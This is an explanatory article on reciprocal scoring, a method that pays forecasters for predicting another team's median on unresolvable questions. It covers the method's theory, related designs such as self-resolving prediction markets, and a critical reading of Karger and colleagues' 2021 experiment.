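# Reciprocal scoring: paying forecasters to predict other forecasters when no answer is available

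## What reciprocal scoring is and the problem it addresses

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters on questions whose answers nobody can check in time. Organisers divide forecasters into separate teams, ask each person to predict the median (the middle value) of the other team's forecasts, and pay more for closer predictions, without waiting for the event itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* and tested it in a randomised experiment, where participants rewarded this way forecast about as accurately as people rewarded for predicting real outcomes.

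### How tournaments reward accuracy

Reciprocal scoring grew out of forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe these as competitions on equal terms that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. The best-known series began in 2011 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Its questions were ones that events would settle within a few weeks to several months (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021). One question was whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013 (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, 2014).

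Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the horizons were kept short because the aim was to improve intelligence analysts' probability judgments, and the analysts needed quick feedback to improve. The question writers also kept to events they thought were between 10% and 90% likely, since a question doesn't separate good forecasters from bad ones if everyone gets it right or nobody can do better than chance.

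Tournaments of this sort commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose she believes the chance is 70%. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she hedges and says 50%, it is also 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

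The guarantee covers forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty. It may fail for those who want to finish first, because a long-shot answer can improve their chance of doing so. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* notes this problem with the IARPA leaderboards.

The tournaments also identified the people reciprocal scoring depends on. The Good Judgment Project, the research team of the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, looked for individuals who stayed accurate from one set of questions to the next and called the best of them, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues report that over more than 400 questions in four years, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

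### Questions that supply no outcome

A proper scoring rule can score a forecast only once the outcome is known. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, pointed out that the traditional methods for getting honest opinions from experts all assume that the outcome will be observed, and that this assumption is often unreasonable.

Sometimes the outcome is too far in the future. Karger and colleagues give the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. An organiser could promise to pay forecasters in a hundred years, but that would motivate hardly anyone to do a week's research now, and nobody could learn from the result until then.

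Questions about the effects of policies are unanswerable for a different reason. Once a government has acted, no one can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Karger and colleagues explain why comparing answers to conditional questions would give a misleading estimate of a policy's effect. Forecasters could be asked how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't, then scored on whichever question comes to apply. But governments are most likely to impose a mandate when an epidemic is going badly, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still correctly predict more deaths with the mandate.

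The remedy is to ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with everything else held equal, and to compare the answer with a forecast made without the policy. This comparison isolates the policy's effect. But governments almost never adopt a policy suddenly for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, so no event will resolve the question.

Forecasts of catastrophes are hard to reward because the catastrophe may prevent payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 schemes for rewarding unverifiable reports, gives the example of a manager who wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. An adviser whom the firm pays after the quarter ends will get nothing if it goes bankrupt, so he does best to report a zero chance of bankruptcy whatever the real risk. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the risk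 of human extinction at *p* and reports *q* faces a Brier penalty only if humanity survives, so her expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest at *q* = 0 for every value of *p*, so a rule that is proper for elections here rewards forecasters for reporting no risk.

Unresolvable questions are those whose answers will never be known or will come too late to reward anyone. They also arise outside forecasting. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a social media company deciding whether a post is misinformation. Questions that are merely expensive to check are not unresolvable. Lehmann observes that a proper scoring rule still gives forecasters an incentive to be honest as long as there is some chance of a check, so a funder could ask whether each of ten studies will replicate, rerun only one, and still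 reward honest answers on all ten. He thinks organisers should score against the truth whenever it is available, because honesty is then a forecaster's best policy regardless of what anyone else reports.

The main problem with paying forecasters a flat fee for their opinions is that they have no financial reason to put in effort. A considered forecast takes hours of reading, but a guess earns the same fee. The organiser also cannot tell afterwards which forecasters were any good.

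### The procedure

In Karger and colleagues' method, the organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records, ideally superforecasters, and divide them into two or more teams that have no contact with one another. Members of a team may share evidence and argue, but each submits her own forecast, knowing that her prize depends on how close it is to the other team's median. The organisers pay the prizes when forecasting closes, and each prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. The organisers want the forecasts themselves, which they usually pool across teams.

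Say the question is the probability of some disaster before 2100, and the five members of the other team answer 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 30%. Their median is 8%. A forecaster who said 6% is two points away and takes a penalty of 4. Her teammate who said 20% is twelve points away and takes a penalty of 144. The other team's members are scored the same way against her team's median. None of these penalties depends on whether the disaster happens, so the organisers can pay everyone the same week.

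Reciprocal scoring uses the median rather than the average so that a few outliers can't distort the results. In the example, the average is 11.2%, well above what four of the five forecasters said. If the person at 30% had said 90% instead, the average would have risen to 23.2%, while the median would have stayed at 8%. Under a rule based on averages, the forecaster at 20% would then have beaten the one at 6%, with a penalty of about 10 compared with 296.

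The same arithmetic works for quantities such as deaths or prices. In both 2021 studies, forecasters gave five numbers for each quantity, from one they thought it had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The organisers compared each number with the matching one from the other side.

Accounts of the method differ on whether forecasters are scored as a group or individually. Lehmann describes rewarding a group's members according to how close their group's median comes to the other group's median. In the 2021 paper, the organisers score each person's own forecast against the other team's median. The difference matters for effort because one person in a team of fifty can barely shift the team's median and, under a shared score, could leave the work to others.

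The scoring does not have to run both ways. In the randomised experiment, members of the public were scored against a panel of superforecasters, who were not trying to predict the public in return. In either form, the people whose median serves as the target make up the reference panel.

When a forecaster is penalized by the squared distance between her answer and the panel's median, she expects the smallest penalty if she reports what she actually expects the median to be, just as the Brier score encourages her to report her actual probability for an event. The rule therefore directly rewards intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting what other forecasters will say. The hope is that this amounts to much the same thing as predicting the world. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a November 2021 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, explains the intuition using a Schelling point, an answer people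 can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call scoring against outcomes the gold standard. They call intersubjective measures, such as reciprocal scoring, a silver standard, to be treated warily as imperfect proxies. But with reciprocal scoring, teams can find out within days how well they predicted another team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics. Organisers can also use it for questions that have no outcome, such as which forecasting questions are most worth asking.

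### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of rewarding people for anticipating one another is much older than 2021. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes described an imaginary newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses everyone else's. Keynes meant the contest as an unflattering comparison to the stock market. The forecaster Nuño Sempere compares reciprocal scoring to Keynes's contest in *Better scoring rules* (2022), arguing that it rewards people for predicting mainstream opinion among forecasters instead of reality.

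Output agreement is a practical application of the contest. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, in which two players who cannot communicate see the same image and score when they type the same label. The method is cheap and easy to explain, but a player who recognises an Iberian lynx will do better to type "lynx", because the other player is more likely to type that than the exact species.

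Other designs try to keep the specialist's knowledge. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a peer-prediction method in which a rater reports only her own impression of, say, a product. The system uses that impression to predict the next rater's report, then scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from the same year, each respondent gives both an answer and a prediction of how everyone else's answers will be distributed. The organiser doesn't need to know what respondents believed beforehand, but Lehmann notes that the original version needs a large crowd and works only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

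Proxy scoring rules, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues set out in 2017, are the method most similar to reciprocal scoring. They apply an ordinary proper scoring rule but replace the outcome with a combination of other people's forecasts, such as the average. A crowd's combined estimate can stand in for the truth because it is usually more accurate than a typical member's. Lehmann classes reciprocal scoring as a variation on proxy scoring and also calls it output agreement in groups. Both descriptions are fair, as the formula adds little to earlier methods.

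### What the 2021 paper added, and who wrote it

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they build on this earlier work and claim novelty on other grounds. They present their experiment as the first large-scale test of this type of mechanism, comparing it with both a proper scoring rule and a control group that had no incentive to be accurate. The closest earlier study, on the box-office revenue of films, had 167 participants and no control group. They also applied the method to questions that could never be resolved, ranking policies against COVID-19 during the pandemic, and offered the exercise as a blueprint for policymakers facing similar decisions. Finally, they chose forecasters with proven records, which matters because a panel's median is worth predicting only if the panel is good. This choice is the main difference between their method and related ones, which generally don't select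 participants for skill.

Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors, Mellers and Tetlock, were at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. IARPA and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy supported the work. The four released the paper on 31 October 2021 as a preprint, without peer review. No journal version appears to have followed, and Lehmann was still citing the 2021 text in May 2025.

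Two of the paper's authors, Tetlock and Karger, have since continued this work at the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute announced its launch in December 2022, Tetlock was its chief scientist and Karger was on its core team. Its plans included finding ways to judge and reward answers to unresolvable and far-future questions, and it gave reciprocal scoring as an example.

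## The theory: when predicting others leads to the truth

Reciprocal scoring pays a forecaster for matching other people's forecasts, so it leads her to the truth only if she expects those forecasts to be accurate. Karger and colleagues defend that expectation with a small example and then a formal model.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

In the example, an organiser asks three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see one another's answers. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. The organiser wants the careful answer but doesn't know that it is 500 million.

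An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which nobody can expect a larger reward by changing only their own. This game has three simple equilibria: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else, even if she has done the modelling and is sure that 0 is wrong.

Karger and colleagues remove the two lower equilibria by assuming that Anna always works hard. They also assume that Bob and Charlie know the tournament includes someone like her, though not necessarily who, and that everyone believes careful researchers will reach the same answer. Since Anna will say 500 million, the others can win only by doing the research and giving the same answer. Karger and colleagues add that this would still be true with a million forecasters.

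Anna would break the lazy equilibrium, but only because one mismatch loses everyone the prize. Karger and colleagues use a different rule, in which each prize depends on the distance from the other team's median. Suppose there are two teams of twelve, and Anna says 500 million while her eleven teammates say 0. Their team's median is 0, so everyone on the other team does best to say 0, and Anna's teammates then do best to say 0 as well. The lazy equilibrium survives, and only Anna gets a smaller prize. Seven of the twelve would have to say 500 million to raise the median to that figure.

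The argument would have worked if forecasters were scored against the other team's average instead of its median. If everyone but Anna said 0, her team's average would be about 42 million, so the other team would do best to say 42 million. Her teammates would then raise their answers to match, which would bring her team's average to 80 million, and so on until everyone reached 500 million. The median prevents a few wild answers from moving the target, but here it also prevents the only careful forecaster from moving it.

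Forecasters also score better in the lazy equilibrium, because they match perfectly if they all say 0, whereas careful forecasters rarely agree exactly and so receive small penalties for doing more work. Lehmann makes a similar point about peer prediction, where reviewers who reject every paper earn at least as much as honest ones, and players in one online experiment soon coordinated on false answers of this kind. Forecasters of pandemic deaths are more likely to settle on 100 million than on 0, because two teams with no contact can both find that figure with the same quick search.

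Under the median rule, a forecaster needs to believe that most of the other team will work hard and that they believe the same about her team. This is why the method depends so heavily on superforecasters. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, good forecasters will give the same bad answer as bad forecasters if they expect the bad ones to dominate, and the remedy is a panel whose members are all skilled and know that the others are too.

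Karger and colleagues also suggest choosing people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring regular contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges grade the forecasters' written reasoning. These measures seem sensible, but they would encourage effort just as well if the organiser paid everyone a flat fee.

### The formal model

The mathematical model draws on the work of Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*. Each forecaster first chooses how much effort, *e*, to put in, at a cost *C*(*e*). Her research gives her an estimate that is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*, so more effort makes large errors less likely. She then submits a forecast *f*, and her utility is:

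utility = −*a*(*f* − truth)² − *p*(*f* − average forecast)² − *C*(*e*)

Here *a* is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and *p* is the size of the prize for matching the others. The model uses the others' average, although the studies used the median. Her best forecast is the average of two expectations, weighted by *a* and *p*:

*f* = (*a* × expected truth + *p* × expected average forecast) / (*a* + *p*)

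The paper's text omits the division by *a* + *p*. This is evidently a mistake, because without the division a forecaster with *a* = *p* = 1 who expected both quantities to be 100 would report 200.

Suppose a forecaster's research points to 200. She has nothing else to go on, so 200 is her best estimate of the truth. The others' research is also right on average, so if they report what they find, she expects their average to be 200 too. She therefore reports 200 however the truth and the others' average are weighted. A larger prize also makes effort more worthwhile, because a more precise estimate tends to be closer to both the truth and the other forecasts.

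This result holds only if *a* is above 0, which means that forecasters already care about the truth. The prize rewards agreement even on a wrong answer, so if they cared only about the prize, they could all add 100 to their estimates and nobody would gain by stopping. With *a* above 0, each would want to add a little less than the others, and the exaggeration would shrink to zero.

It also requires forecasters to have no public information, meaning evidence that everyone has and knows the others have. But real forecasters read the same news reports and published models. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyzed a game of this type in which each player has both a private and a public source of information.

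Suppose a public report suggests 100, a forecaster's own research suggests 200, and the two are equally reliable. Her best estimate of the truth is 150. The other forecasters have read the same report. She expects their own research to average 150, so she expects their estimates to average 125, halfway between that and the report. If she also considers what they expect of one another, the figure falls to 112.5, and each further round of this reasoning brings it closer to 100. She therefore gives her own research less weight the more she wants to match the others.

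Let *r* = *p*/(*a* + *p*), the share of her concern that goes to matching others, and let *q* be the precision of the public information. In equilibrium, the weight she puts on her own research is:

(1 − *r*)*e* / (*q* + (1 − *r*)*e*)

An honest forecaster would use *e*/(*q* + *e*). The table shows the effect when *e* = *q* = 1. Errors in private research cancel out in a large crowd, but everyone shares the error in the public information, so the last column is in standard deviations of that error.

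| Prize relative to concern for truth (*p*/*a*) | *r* | Weight on own research | Forecast in the example | Error of a large crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 133 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 109 | 0.91 |

If forecasters care only about the prize, *r* is 1 and they give their own research no weight. This fits a 2014 result by Waggoner and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, that output agreement draws out only common knowledge.

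An organiser who wants an accurate average would like forecasters to give more weight to their private research. By Morris and Shin's formula, the ideal weight for a panel of twelve is 12/13, or 92%, when *e* = *q* = 1, but even honest forecasters give their research only 50%. Morris and Shin caution that their formula assumes private errors are independent. Real forecasters often draw on the same sources, so less of their error cancels out in the average.

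These figures hold effort fixed, but Karger and colleagues expect the prize to raise it. Private precision would have to rise tenfold to make the crowd as accurate at *r* = 0.9 as at *r* = 0. The utility function gives little reason to expect that. Without public information, a prize of nine times *a* makes a small gain in precision ten times as valuable to a forecaster. But when *e* = *q* = 1, the same prize cuts the value of that gain by about two-thirds, because the other forecasts mostly follow the public report and researching the truth does little to help her predict them.

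Morris and Shin likewise conclude that private information loses value in such games, so players have less incentive to acquire it. Myatt and Wallace find that players attend to the clearest sources, even when those sources are inaccurate. Their working-paper version, *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (2009), adds that the information players gather becomes more public as matching each other matters more.

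How serious this is depends on *r*. Karger and colleagues treat *a* as something an organiser can't observe. Superforecasters who take pride in their accuracy may care far more about the truth than about a modest prize. The loss is also small when the public information is good. If *q* is 100 instead of 1, moving from *r* = 0 to *r* = 0.9 raises the crowd's error by less than 1%. The loss is greatest on questions where the public information is weak and a few people have better information.

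### Bias, hidden information and collusion

A forecaster may also report something she doesn't believe because she expects the others to be biased. If she puts the risk of a severe pandemic at 10% but thinks the other team is too optimistic and will say 4%, her best answer is 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question, so assuming they are biased wouldn't improve her score. That argument is reasonable for elections and economic output, but less convincing for events a century away, on which nobody has a track record. Some forecasters in the COVID-19 exercise also later admitted that their reports had departed from their beliefs.

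Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. Even if it changes her mind, she should ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

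The answer depends heavily on each person having a 10% chance of finding the article. If the chance is 1%, the whole team misses it 61% of the time, and a team would need more than 500 members to bring that down to 0.5%. Even at 10%, a team of twelve would miss the article 28% of the time.

Even a forecaster who finds the article can't move her team's median by much on her own. She would have to persuade about half her team, and she has no reason to try because her prize depends on the other team's median, not her own team's. She also can't be sure the other team knows about the article, so both teams could find it and still leave it out of their forecasts.

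Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to a ban on insider trading. People generally approve of such bans, which exist to keep markets fair to other traders, but the organiser of a forecasting tournament wants to learn whatever the insiders know. Lehmann thinks reciprocal scoring gives forecasters more reason to report private information than simple output agreement does, because a group's median may reflect the wisdom of the crowd. He still doubts that experts will share information they think the reference panel lacks.

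The last worry is cheating, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers and skip the analysis. Karger and colleagues propose hiding who is on which team, monitoring how forecasters reason, and using more than two teams. They also suggest scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams.

The median already offers some protection, since one friend can't persuade a team of fifty to adopt an arbitrary number. A friend who reveals her team's current median is a bigger threat, because a cheat needs only that number. According to Astral Codex Ten, the safeguards probably wouldn't stop a determined cheat, but people can cheat in any tournament and most tournaments still work well enough.

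### Self-resolving prediction markets

Karger later helped design the self-resolving prediction market, which gives forecasters a better reason to use what only they know (Srinivasan and colleagues, first released in 2023 and revised in 2025). Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own evidence and states a probability. After every forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast replaces the outcome in calculating the rewards.

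The last forecaster, called the reference agent, is a better stand-in for the truth than a separate team because she has seen everything that came before. An earlier forecaster who has read the untranslated article can expect later forecasters to notice her forecast, infer that she knows something and adjust their own. Her evidence therefore affects the reference agent's forecast, which determines her reward.

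The organiser pays each forecaster for improving on the forecast before hers. If she moves the probability from *x* to *y* and the last forecaster says *z*, she receives:

*z* ln(*y*/*x*) + (1 − *z*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*))

Suppose she raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. She gains about 0.17 if the last forecaster says 80%, and loses about 0.09 if the last forecaster says 50%. If she had repeated 50%, she would have received nothing in either case.

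Letting later forecasters see a forecaster's answer can tempt her to mislead them. In the paper's example, the market starts at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence will lead her to either 49% or 99%. The next forecaster, who serves as the reference agent, knows almost nothing. If the first forecaster's honest answer is 49%, she can earn more by claiming 99%, because the next forecaster will believe her and also say about 99%, and the rule pays more for two confident forecasts that agree than for two uncertain ones.

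The solution is to put many other forecasters between her and the reference agent, so that their evidence outweighs a lie. The organiser pays the last *k* forecasters a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a bound on how large *k* must be. If everyone's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, 45 more forecasters are enough for her to expect the final probability to be within one percentage point of her own, whatever she reports. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the bound rises to 149.

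Random closing keeps forecasters from knowing whether their own answer will be the reference. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which discusses the design as a possible part of another system, calls this a clever trick because the last trader is extremely powerful and could otherwise exploit the position.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if *k* is large enough. In fact each forecaster does strictly worse by lying, provided that she expects the others to be honest. The proof assumes that:

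- forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and know this about one another;
- they start from the same prior beliefs;
- different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so others can work out what a forecaster saw from what she said;
- each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed;
- nobody's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

Most of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. Independence is hard to satisfy when forecasters read the same newspapers and, according to the paper, may fail when gathering evidence takes effort. The paper leaves that effort, risk aversion and practical tests to future work. The lazy equilibrium still exists, but among the forecasters whose answers are scored, only the first can earn anything from it, because nobody after her improves on the previous answer.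 This is an advance on reciprocal scoring, where a team that copies the obvious answer can win the full prize.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a simpler, related design in which experts trade with play money and discuss their evidence by chat. A random draw settles the market, and the final price sets the probability that it settles as "yes". The paper argues that traders can easily reach an equilibrium in which they share what they know, but says that part of the supporting reasoning is not fully formalised.

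In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024), Peter McCluskey raises an objection about manipulation. If *M* of a market's *N* traders want to push the answer in one direction, one of them will make the final forecast with probability *M*/*N*. He considers this a real improvement on markets that pay out at the price at a chosen moment, because a manipulator could set that price. But he thinks the assumption that traders are honest is shaky when everyone knows that no outcome will ever settle the question.

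Manipulators can also distort the answers of traders who don't want to mislead anyone. The payment rule rewards a trader for reporting the final forecast she expects. If she believes the probability is 20% but sees a 10% chance that a manipulator will finish the market at 99%, her best report is about 28%. A similar concern applies to *Carroll Mechanisms*, because its proof covers only traders who don't care what the answer is. On a politically contested question, some people would willingly lose money to move the published number.

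Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser with *k* trusted forecasters could place them at the end of the market. This would keep manipulators out of the final position, but the organiser would again need a panel she already trusted to be honest and skilled.

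## Controlled experiments: does it match scoring against outcomes?

Nobody can check whether reciprocal scoring gives accurate answers to unresolvable questions, so in Study 1 Karger and colleagues tested it on questions that would resolve within a month. They registered the design and main analysis in advance, which kept them from picking whichever comparison turned out best. In a pre-test almost a year earlier, with different questions and forecasters, they had found no significant difference between reciprocal scoring and scoring against outcomes, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

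### How the experiment worked

On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,479 people from the survey site Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June. Half the questions were about COVID-19: cases in New York City, new cases and deaths in India, and the number of people vaccinated in India and in the United States. The others were about the price of oil, the value of the S&P 500 share index, the day's highest temperature in New York and in Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Participants received a link to past data for each question and could spend up to five minutes on research. They then estimated the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each quantity.

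Karger and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of three arms:

- outcome scoring (423 people), where the five forecasters closest to what actually happened would each win $100;
- reciprocal scoring (428 people), where the same prizes would go to the five closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters;
- control (433 people), where a lottery would decide who won the five prizes.

Everyone also received $5. Spread across an arm, the prizes came to only about $1.20 a person.

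These counts leave out 195 people who failed attention or comprehension checks, gave illogical percentiles on at least two questions, or finished in under 15 minutes. Removing the fast finishers may have hidden some of the benefit of scoring, because a prize for accuracy should discourage people from hurrying.

### The results

The main measure used only each person's 50th percentile, or middle estimate. Karger and colleagues squared the difference between that estimate and the true value, then averaged the squares over the ten questions. They rescaled the results so the control arm had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Lower numbers mean smaller errors.

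| | Outcome scoring | Reciprocal scoring | Control | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of middle estimate, median person | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.87 |
| Error of middle estimate, average | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.83 |
| Error of all five numbers, median person | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| Error of all five numbers, average | −0.29 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| Median minutes on the survey | 41.5 | 43.8 | 37.1 | 134.5 |
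| Median sources per question | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The median participant did almost equally well under either kind of scoring. The two scored arms did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.40) or on any single question. The reciprocal arm was more accurate than the control arm (*p* = 0.001), and the superforecasters were more accurate than everyone else. Each kind of scoring closed about a third of the gap between the control arm and the superforecasters.

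The two scored arms also seem to have worked about equally hard. The differences between them in time spent (*p* = 0.48) and sources consulted (*p* = 0.72) could easily be due to chance. Both arms took four to seven minutes longer than the control arm, but the timing covered the whole survey, including extra pages about the scoring, so it isn't clear how much of the additional time went into forecasting.

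### What "as accurate" means

Karger and colleagues conclude that reciprocal scoring was as accurate as outcome scoring. A *p*-value of 0.40 shows only that they didn't detect a difference, and the averages in the table give an idea of how large a difference they could have missed. Outcome scoring was ahead by 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. The standard deviations were 0.94 in the outcome arm and 1.01 in the reciprocal arm, so the standard error of that difference is:

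√(0.94²/423 + 1.01²/428) ≈ 0.067

The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.067, or about −0.07 to 0.19. Outcome scoring improved on the control arm by only 0.18. The data are therefore compatible both with reciprocal scoring being slightly better than outcome scoring and with it being no better than the control.

On these averages, reciprocal scoring kept an estimated two-thirds of the benefit (0.12 out of 0.18). The medians are more favourable, at 0.18 out of 0.19. The averages depend heavily on a few people with very large errors, but leaving out the least accurate 10% of each arm raises the share only to about 70% (0.12 out of 0.17).

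To show that two methods are equally good, researchers usually decide in advance how small a difference would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. If they would accept losing half the benefit of outcome scoring, or 0.09, they would need about 900 people in each arm, even if they observed no difference.

The advantage over the control arm is also less certain when measured by averages, at 0.12 with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.25. The far more convincing *p*-value of 0.001 comes from a test that ranks participants by accuracy and ignores the size of their errors. Karger and colleagues chose this test in advance, and it suits data with a few extreme errors. The result supports the claim that reciprocal scoring helped the typical participant, but it is weaker evidence on whether the method prevented the worst forecasts.

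### Why outcome scoring won on ranges

Outcome scoring did significantly better on the secondary measure (*p* = 0.03), which adds up the squared distances of all five percentiles from the outcome. This measure rewards ranges that are too narrow, so the result doesn't show that outcome scoring produced better-judged ranges.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a forecaster who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for the temperature in New York, when the true value is 75. Her error is 15² + 5² + 5² + 15² + 25² = 1,125. Another forecaster could have the same middle estimate but give 79, 79.5, 80, 80.5 and 81. He puts only a 5% chance on a temperature below 79, so 75 should have surprised him. Yet his error is 4² + 4.5² + 5² + 5.5² + 6² = 127.5, about a ninth of hers.

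A proper scoring rule for percentiles would weight errors above and below the outcome according to the percentile being forecast. For the 5th percentile, each degree of error adds 0.95 to the penalty if the outcome falls below the stated number but only 0.05 if it falls above. The two weights are equal for the 50th percentile and reversed for the 95th. Under this rule the wide forecast gets a penalty of 9.5 and the narrow one about 11.4, so the forecaster who admitted her uncertainty does better.

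The published medians suggest that the outcome arm's narrower ranges explain at least part of the result. On eight of the ten questions, the gap between the lowest and highest of the five medians was smaller in the outcome arm than in the reciprocal arm, and on the other two it was the same. For new cases in India, the outcome arm's medians ran from about 74,000 to 158,000, and the reciprocal arm's from 65,000 to 197,000. The instructions may have contributed to this difference. In one example shown to the outcome arm, the narrower of two ranges scored better, although another example warned against overconfidence. In the reciprocal arm's examples, people scored better when the width of their ranges matched the superforecasters'.

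The flaw also limits what the experiment can show about proper scoring rules. Karger and colleagues say the outcome arm used one, but squared distance is not a proper rule for percentiles. Paying only the five best forecasters distorts the incentives further by encouraging long shots, a complaint Lehmann makes about most experiments in the field. A properly designed outcome arm might have been harder for reciprocal scoring to match.

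### What the participants were predicting

In Study 1, the superforecasters on the reference panel competed for prizes based on outcomes. Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions with no available outcomes, where the panel's own rewards would have to depend on agreement. The experiment therefore tested how people behave when they have to predict an accurate panel, but not whether the panel stays accurate when it is rewarded for agreement.

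Participants were instead told in the instructions that the superforecasters' scores would depend on how well they matched other superforecasters. The same page said that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, because superforecasters are known to be very accurate. In theory, forecasters should work out this strategy for themselves, but here it was given to them.

They seem to have followed the advice. If they had been trying to predict superforecasters in particular, their answers should have been closer to the panel's than those of people predicting outcomes. But on seven of the ten questions, the outcome arm's median was closer to the superforecasters' median. For new cases in India, the superforecasters said about 75,000, the outcome arm 118,000 and the reciprocal arm 122,000. The differences are small, and ordinary participants may have been unable to guess how superforecasters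 think. Still, we would expect this pattern if both arms had treated the task as ordinary forecasting.

Participants also had little reason to do anything else, because everyone had the same link to past data and only a few minutes for research. Few would have known anything they expected the panel to miss. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether specialists hold back private information when rewarded for agreement.

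Lehmann argues that the set-up was much closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. Proxy scoring needs a suitable stand-in for the outcome, as Witkowski and colleagues explain in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, and a panel of superforecasters is an obvious choice. Participants may have believed that the panel was far more accurate than they were. That would have given them a stronger incentive to be honest than predicting a group of similar skill would, as members of two matched teams do. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might respond differently and be better at colluding.

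There is a reasonable case for Karger and colleagues' own reading. They always intended the reference panel to consist of people with excellent records, and they say the method can take several forms. Participants also believed that the panel was being scored on agreement, so to them the incentives looked like those of a real reciprocal-scoring tournament. Lehmann overlooks this when he writes that participants weren't told how the superforecasters were scored. The results are good evidence that ordinary people make an effort when they have to match experts, but they don't show how the experts would behave if they were scored on agreement themselves.

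### Was the control group a fair comparison?

Lehmann argues that when forecasts can't be scored against outcomes, the standard to beat is asking people what they think, for a flat fee or no fee. By that standard, the study's most important comparison is with the control arm.

However, the two scored arms also differed from the control arm in their instructions. The scored arms' instructions explained what superforecasters are, said that the researchers hoped to find new ones, offered the five best participants a place in future competitions, and gave worked examples of good and bad forecasts. The control arm's instructions told participants to answer as naturally as if they were talking with friends, and said that nobody would contact them about their accuracy. The control arm's wording may have discouraged effort that participants would have made if politely asked.

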